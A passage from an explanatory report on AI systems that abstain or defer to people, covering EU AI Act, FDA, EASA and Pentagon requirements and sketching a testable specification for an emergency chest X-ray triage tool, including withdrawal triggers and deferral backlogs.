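| Simulated team accuracy | Which thresholds are worth testing with people? | It assumes that a deferral doesn't change how people decide |
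| Randomised team trial | Do people decide better with abstention? | Unrealistic cases, staff or abstention rules limit what it says about real use |
| Review needed for a target (READY) | How much human work does a required reliability take? | The result depends on how good the reviewers are, which may be an assumption |
| Stress test with a fixed threshold | Does the system abstain more when its inputs get worse? | It covers only the kinds of damage the evaluator included |

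## What do regulators require, and how can the requirement be specified?

Regulators mostly require that a person can overrule a high-risk AI system. They rarely require the system to report its confidence or to decline a case. The EU's AI Act is binding but general, and the more specific guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is optional. A hospital that wants a system to abstain usually has to write that requirement itself, for example in the purchase contract.

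### The EU AI Act

The Act divides duties between the *provider*, usually the company that develops a system, and the *deployer*, such as the hospital or police force that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions that state its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output "where applicable" and specify the input data "when appropriate". A manual that says an X-ray system is only for adults may satisfy the article even if the system scores a child's X-ray without a warning.

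The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues confirmed what a deferral meant and still left more conditions untreated.

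Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police if they consider the check disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a figure or specify how to count abstentions. The provider of the system in the first X-ray example could therefore advertise its 95% accuracy at 60% coverage, even though the system is 86% accurate on all patients. The article also allows, but does not require, backup or fail-safe plans, which could include abstention.

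The European Commission's *Article 26* sets duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It also bars police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face recognition search of recorded images. This rule resembles the Kentucky ruling on uncorroborated AI matches, and neither specifies what other evidence is enough.

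None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A tool for emergency triage could fall into both groups, so a cautious hospital would plan for the earlier date.

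### FDA guidance on clinical software

US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, but its advice on meeting the conditions is not binding.

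To meet the last condition, FDA recommends that the output show missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. For example, software that suggests treatments for kidney failure should show which expected items are missing from the patient's record. In this guidance, FDA doesn't ask for a confidence score or an abstention option.

The exemption gives developers a reason to add data-quality flags to software for decisions that are not urgent. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is still regulated as a device, partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. X-ray tools are still regulated because they analyse images. A missing flag could do the most harm in these systems, but the exemption does not cover them, so the device rules or the buyer must require the flags.

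In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* notes that the agency no longer considers urgency and automation when judging whether software merely supports a decision, though it still considers both when judging whether a clinician can review the recommendation independently. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Software therefore doesn't need to list bad options alongside the appropriate one, but the clinician has nothing to compare the recommendation against.

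### FDA's draft for AI devices

FDA's guidance for regulated devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is more relevant to abstention. FDA asks companies to explain how they chose thresholds and calibrated the output. It also asks them to describe the statistical confidence of predictions in a public summary, "as applicable". That summary can give an average for all patients, so FDA is not recommending here that devices show a confidence score for each patient.

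In the draft, FDA also warns against leaving rejected cases out of the accuracy figures. Suppose two phone apps diagnose skin disease from 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 and correctly diagnoses 95% of the rest, while app B rejects 50 and correctly diagnoses 88% of the rest. FDA suggests reporting the share of rejected cases and recalculating accuracy with those cases counted as errors, which gives 76% for A and 84% for B.

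One hypothetical device in the draft does abstain. It screens heart recordings for "Disease X" and displays an error message when a recording fails its quality checks. The example doesn't specify who should then examine the patient.

In July 2026, FDA still labelled the document a draft, "not for implementation". The final version is on FDA's B-list, the lower-priority part of its list of planned guidance.

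### Aviation and the military

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed the most detailed treatment of confidence. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks developers to define an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the system should work. For a camera that helps pilots find a runway, this might include daylight, a minimum visibility and certain runway markings. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within that range and whether its outputs reach a specified level of confidence. Users should learn in training what to do when either check fails, but neither check requires the system to abstain.

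In November 2025 EASA began turning these ideas into formal guidance by publishing a notice of proposed amendment. The proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance", which are recognised ways to satisfy an aviation rule. A developer can propose a different way if it achieves the same result.

The main Pentagon policy in this area, Directive 3000.09, binds the US military and concerns autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area, it must stop or ask the operator for further input, which is a form of deferral. The directive doesn't set the same rule for separate planning software, such as Maven, that recommends targets to people.

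The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI cover such software. They call for systems that people can understand and switch off, but they don't specify a confidence score. The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets. Neither specifies what software should do when a target's record is out of date, and before the Minab strike commanders were able to set aside alerts about out-of-date records.

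The table compares what these texts ask of the system itself:

| Text | Status | Confidence score | Data-quality flag | Abstention | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | Binding, from 2027 or 2028 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Power to disregard, reverse and stop |
| FDA on decision support | Advice | Not mentioned | Recommended | Not mentioned | Clinician can review the basis |
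| FDA on AI devices | Draft advice | In the public summary, as applicable | Describe any input checks | Appears in an example | Depends on the device |
| EASA on machine learning | Proposals | Monitor output confidence | Monitor the design range | No general requirement | Depends on the level of automation |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding on the US military, weapons only | Not required | Not required | Stop or ask if the engagement can't proceed as intended | Human judgement over force |

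Leaving some of this open is defensible because the AI Act covers systems as different as exam grading and border control, and a compulsory confidence percentage could do harm if it were badly calibrated. Buyers of a particular system can set much more precise requirements.

### A specification for an X-ray triage tool

Suppose a hospital's emergency department takes 240 adult chest X-rays a day and wants a tool to prioritize them for reading. The tool labels each one "pneumonia likely", "pneumonia unlikely" or "not assessed". A radiologist eventually reads every X-ray, but those labelled "pneumonia unlikely" may wait up to eight hours. Radiologists can't see the label until they have recorded their own reading, so the hospital can check the tool against an independent opinion.

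The requirement could read as follows, with a test for each clause:

| Clause | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs | Frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over, taken within the past two hours on a machine from an agreed list | Send 100 X-rays that each break one of these rules. The tool declines all 100. |
| Conditions for declining | The X-ray breaks an input rule, fails the quality check or is too unlike the training data, or the probability of pneumonia is between 1.5% and 70% | Send 100 images with part of a lung missing. The tool declines at least 95. Check the logged probabilities for the rest of the test set. |
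| Wording | "Pneumonia NOT ASSESSED: left lung cut off. This is not a negative result. Radiologist will read by 14:35. Do not delay urgent treatment." No probability appears. | In a randomised simulation, the upper 95% confidence bound on any rise in missed treatments, compared with no tool, is below 3 percentage points. |
| Maximum selective risk | 6% of all "likely" and "unlikely" labels, and 2% of "unlikely" labels | On 2,000 consecutive local X-rays, the upper 95% confidence bound is below each limit. |
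| Minimum coverage | 70% of all adult chest X-rays, and 60% for patients over 75 | Count every X-ray in the same 2,000, including those that fail the quality check. |
| Deferred cases | The duty radiologist reads 95% within 30 minutes. A second radiologist joins when more than four are waiting. | Run a three-hour drill with 20 deferrals an hour. |
| Logging | For every case, record the input, software version, label, reason for declining, operator's decision and times. For an override, also record who made it and why. Keep the log for two years. | An auditor picks 50 cases, including 20 overrides, and reconstructs each from the log. |
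| Withdrawal | Switch the tool off if a block of 500 judged cases contains 45 or more errors, or if coverage stays below 50% for an hour. Only the head of radiology can restart it. | Simulate both failures and confirm that the tool stops and staff return to the usual reading order. |

The probability limits of 1.5% and 70% come from the earlier example, in which a missed case of pneumonia is 20 times as bad as a false alarm and a review is 0.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that weighs these outcomes differently would need different limits.

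The limit on selective risk needs a confidence bound because a tool can pass a small test by luck. Suppose the tool judges 1,400 of the 2,000 X-rays and gets 60 wrong. Its error rate is 4.3%, with an upper bound of about 5.3%, which is below the 6% limit, so it passes. With 80 errors, it would fail even though its error rate is 5.7%, because the upper bound is about 6.8%.

The withdrawal trigger, 45 or more errors in a block of 500 judged cases, has to avoid both false alarms and long delays. A tool with a true error rate of 6% would set it off in about one block in 200. If the error rate had risen to 10%, the tool would set it off in about four blocks in five. At 70% coverage the hospital collects 500 judged cases in three days, although confirming the diagnoses will take longer.

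The log includes cases in which the operator followed the tool, because the override rate can't be calculated without them. A rate near zero could mean that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking it. Keeping the log for two years goes well beyond the six months that the European Commission gives as the AI Act's usual minimum.

### When deferrals arrive together

When many systems request help at once, replies can be delayed. Waymo's driverless taxis had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited for replies, which added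 to the congestion.

Each request may have been sensible by itself. But one event had made many cars uncertain at the same time, so the usual number of requests was a poor guide to how many staff the company would need.

The same could happen in the X-ray department. At 70% coverage the tool defers 72 X-rays a day, or three an hour. If each takes five minutes, the duty radiologist spends 15 minutes an hour on them. But if a software update changed the image format during a busy evening, the tool might defer all 20 X-rays that arrive each hour. One radiologist can read only 12, so the queue would grow by eight an hour. After three hours 24 patients would be waiting, and the newest would wait two hours for a reading the hospital promised within 30 minutes.

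A second radiologist would raise capacity to 24 an hour, which is enough. The coverage trigger would also switch off the tool after an hour, and emergency doctors would go back to deciding which X-rays were urgent. Staff need to practise that arrangement, since they may rarely use it once the tool is in place.

Waymo responded partly by giving its cars information about power cuts, so they could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. That makes sense if the cars were usually right and the confirmations added little. A hospital shouldn't let its tool become less cautious just because the queue is long, since the images causing the queue may be the ones it can't read. Any emergency threshold should pass the same tests as the normal one.

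### Objections on cost, delay and liability

Testing a tool against a specification like this takes a lot of radiologists' time. If two radiologists each spend five minutes on each of 2,000 X-rays, establishing the correct answers takes about 333 hours. Hospitals could share some of this work, but each would still need a smaller local test because its machines and patients differ. The on-call radiologist is a continuing cost. A clinic with no radiologist might do better with a tool that always answers, or with no tool, than with one that defers cases when nobody is available to read them. The clinic can see this problem from the specification before it buys the tool.

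Abstention can also delay treatment. A patient who can't breathe shouldn't wait 30 minutes because the tool abstained, so the message includes an instruction to go ahead with urgent treatment. For less urgent patients, the delay from abstention should be compared with the delay from a wrong label. A patient with pneumonia whom the tool labels "unlikely" could wait eight hours for a radiologist. But if the tool abstains on too many easy cases, reading them delays the difficult ones, which the minimum coverage is meant to prevent.

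A vendor may worry about liability if a log of low confidence scores could become evidence that it knew its product was unreliable. Doctors may worry too, since the log will show every time they overrode a label that turned out to be right. They could respond by following the tool even when they disagree, which would make automation bias worse. The hospital can't promise that a court will never see the log, but it can reduce this pressure by reviewing overrides to find faults in the tool, and by also reviewing wrong labels that nobody overrode.

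Keeping no log is also risky. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The log may be the best defence for a vendor whose tool abstained correctly.

A vendor could also use abstention to avoid blame. If its tool declines every difficult case, the vendor can claim a very low error rate and leave the doctor responsible for those cases. A minimum coverage requirement limits this, but the contract should also make the vendor responsible for failures to abstain. If the tool labels a child's X-ray "pneumonia unlikely" when the specification required it to decline, the vendor shouldn't be able to argue that the doctor could have ignored the label.
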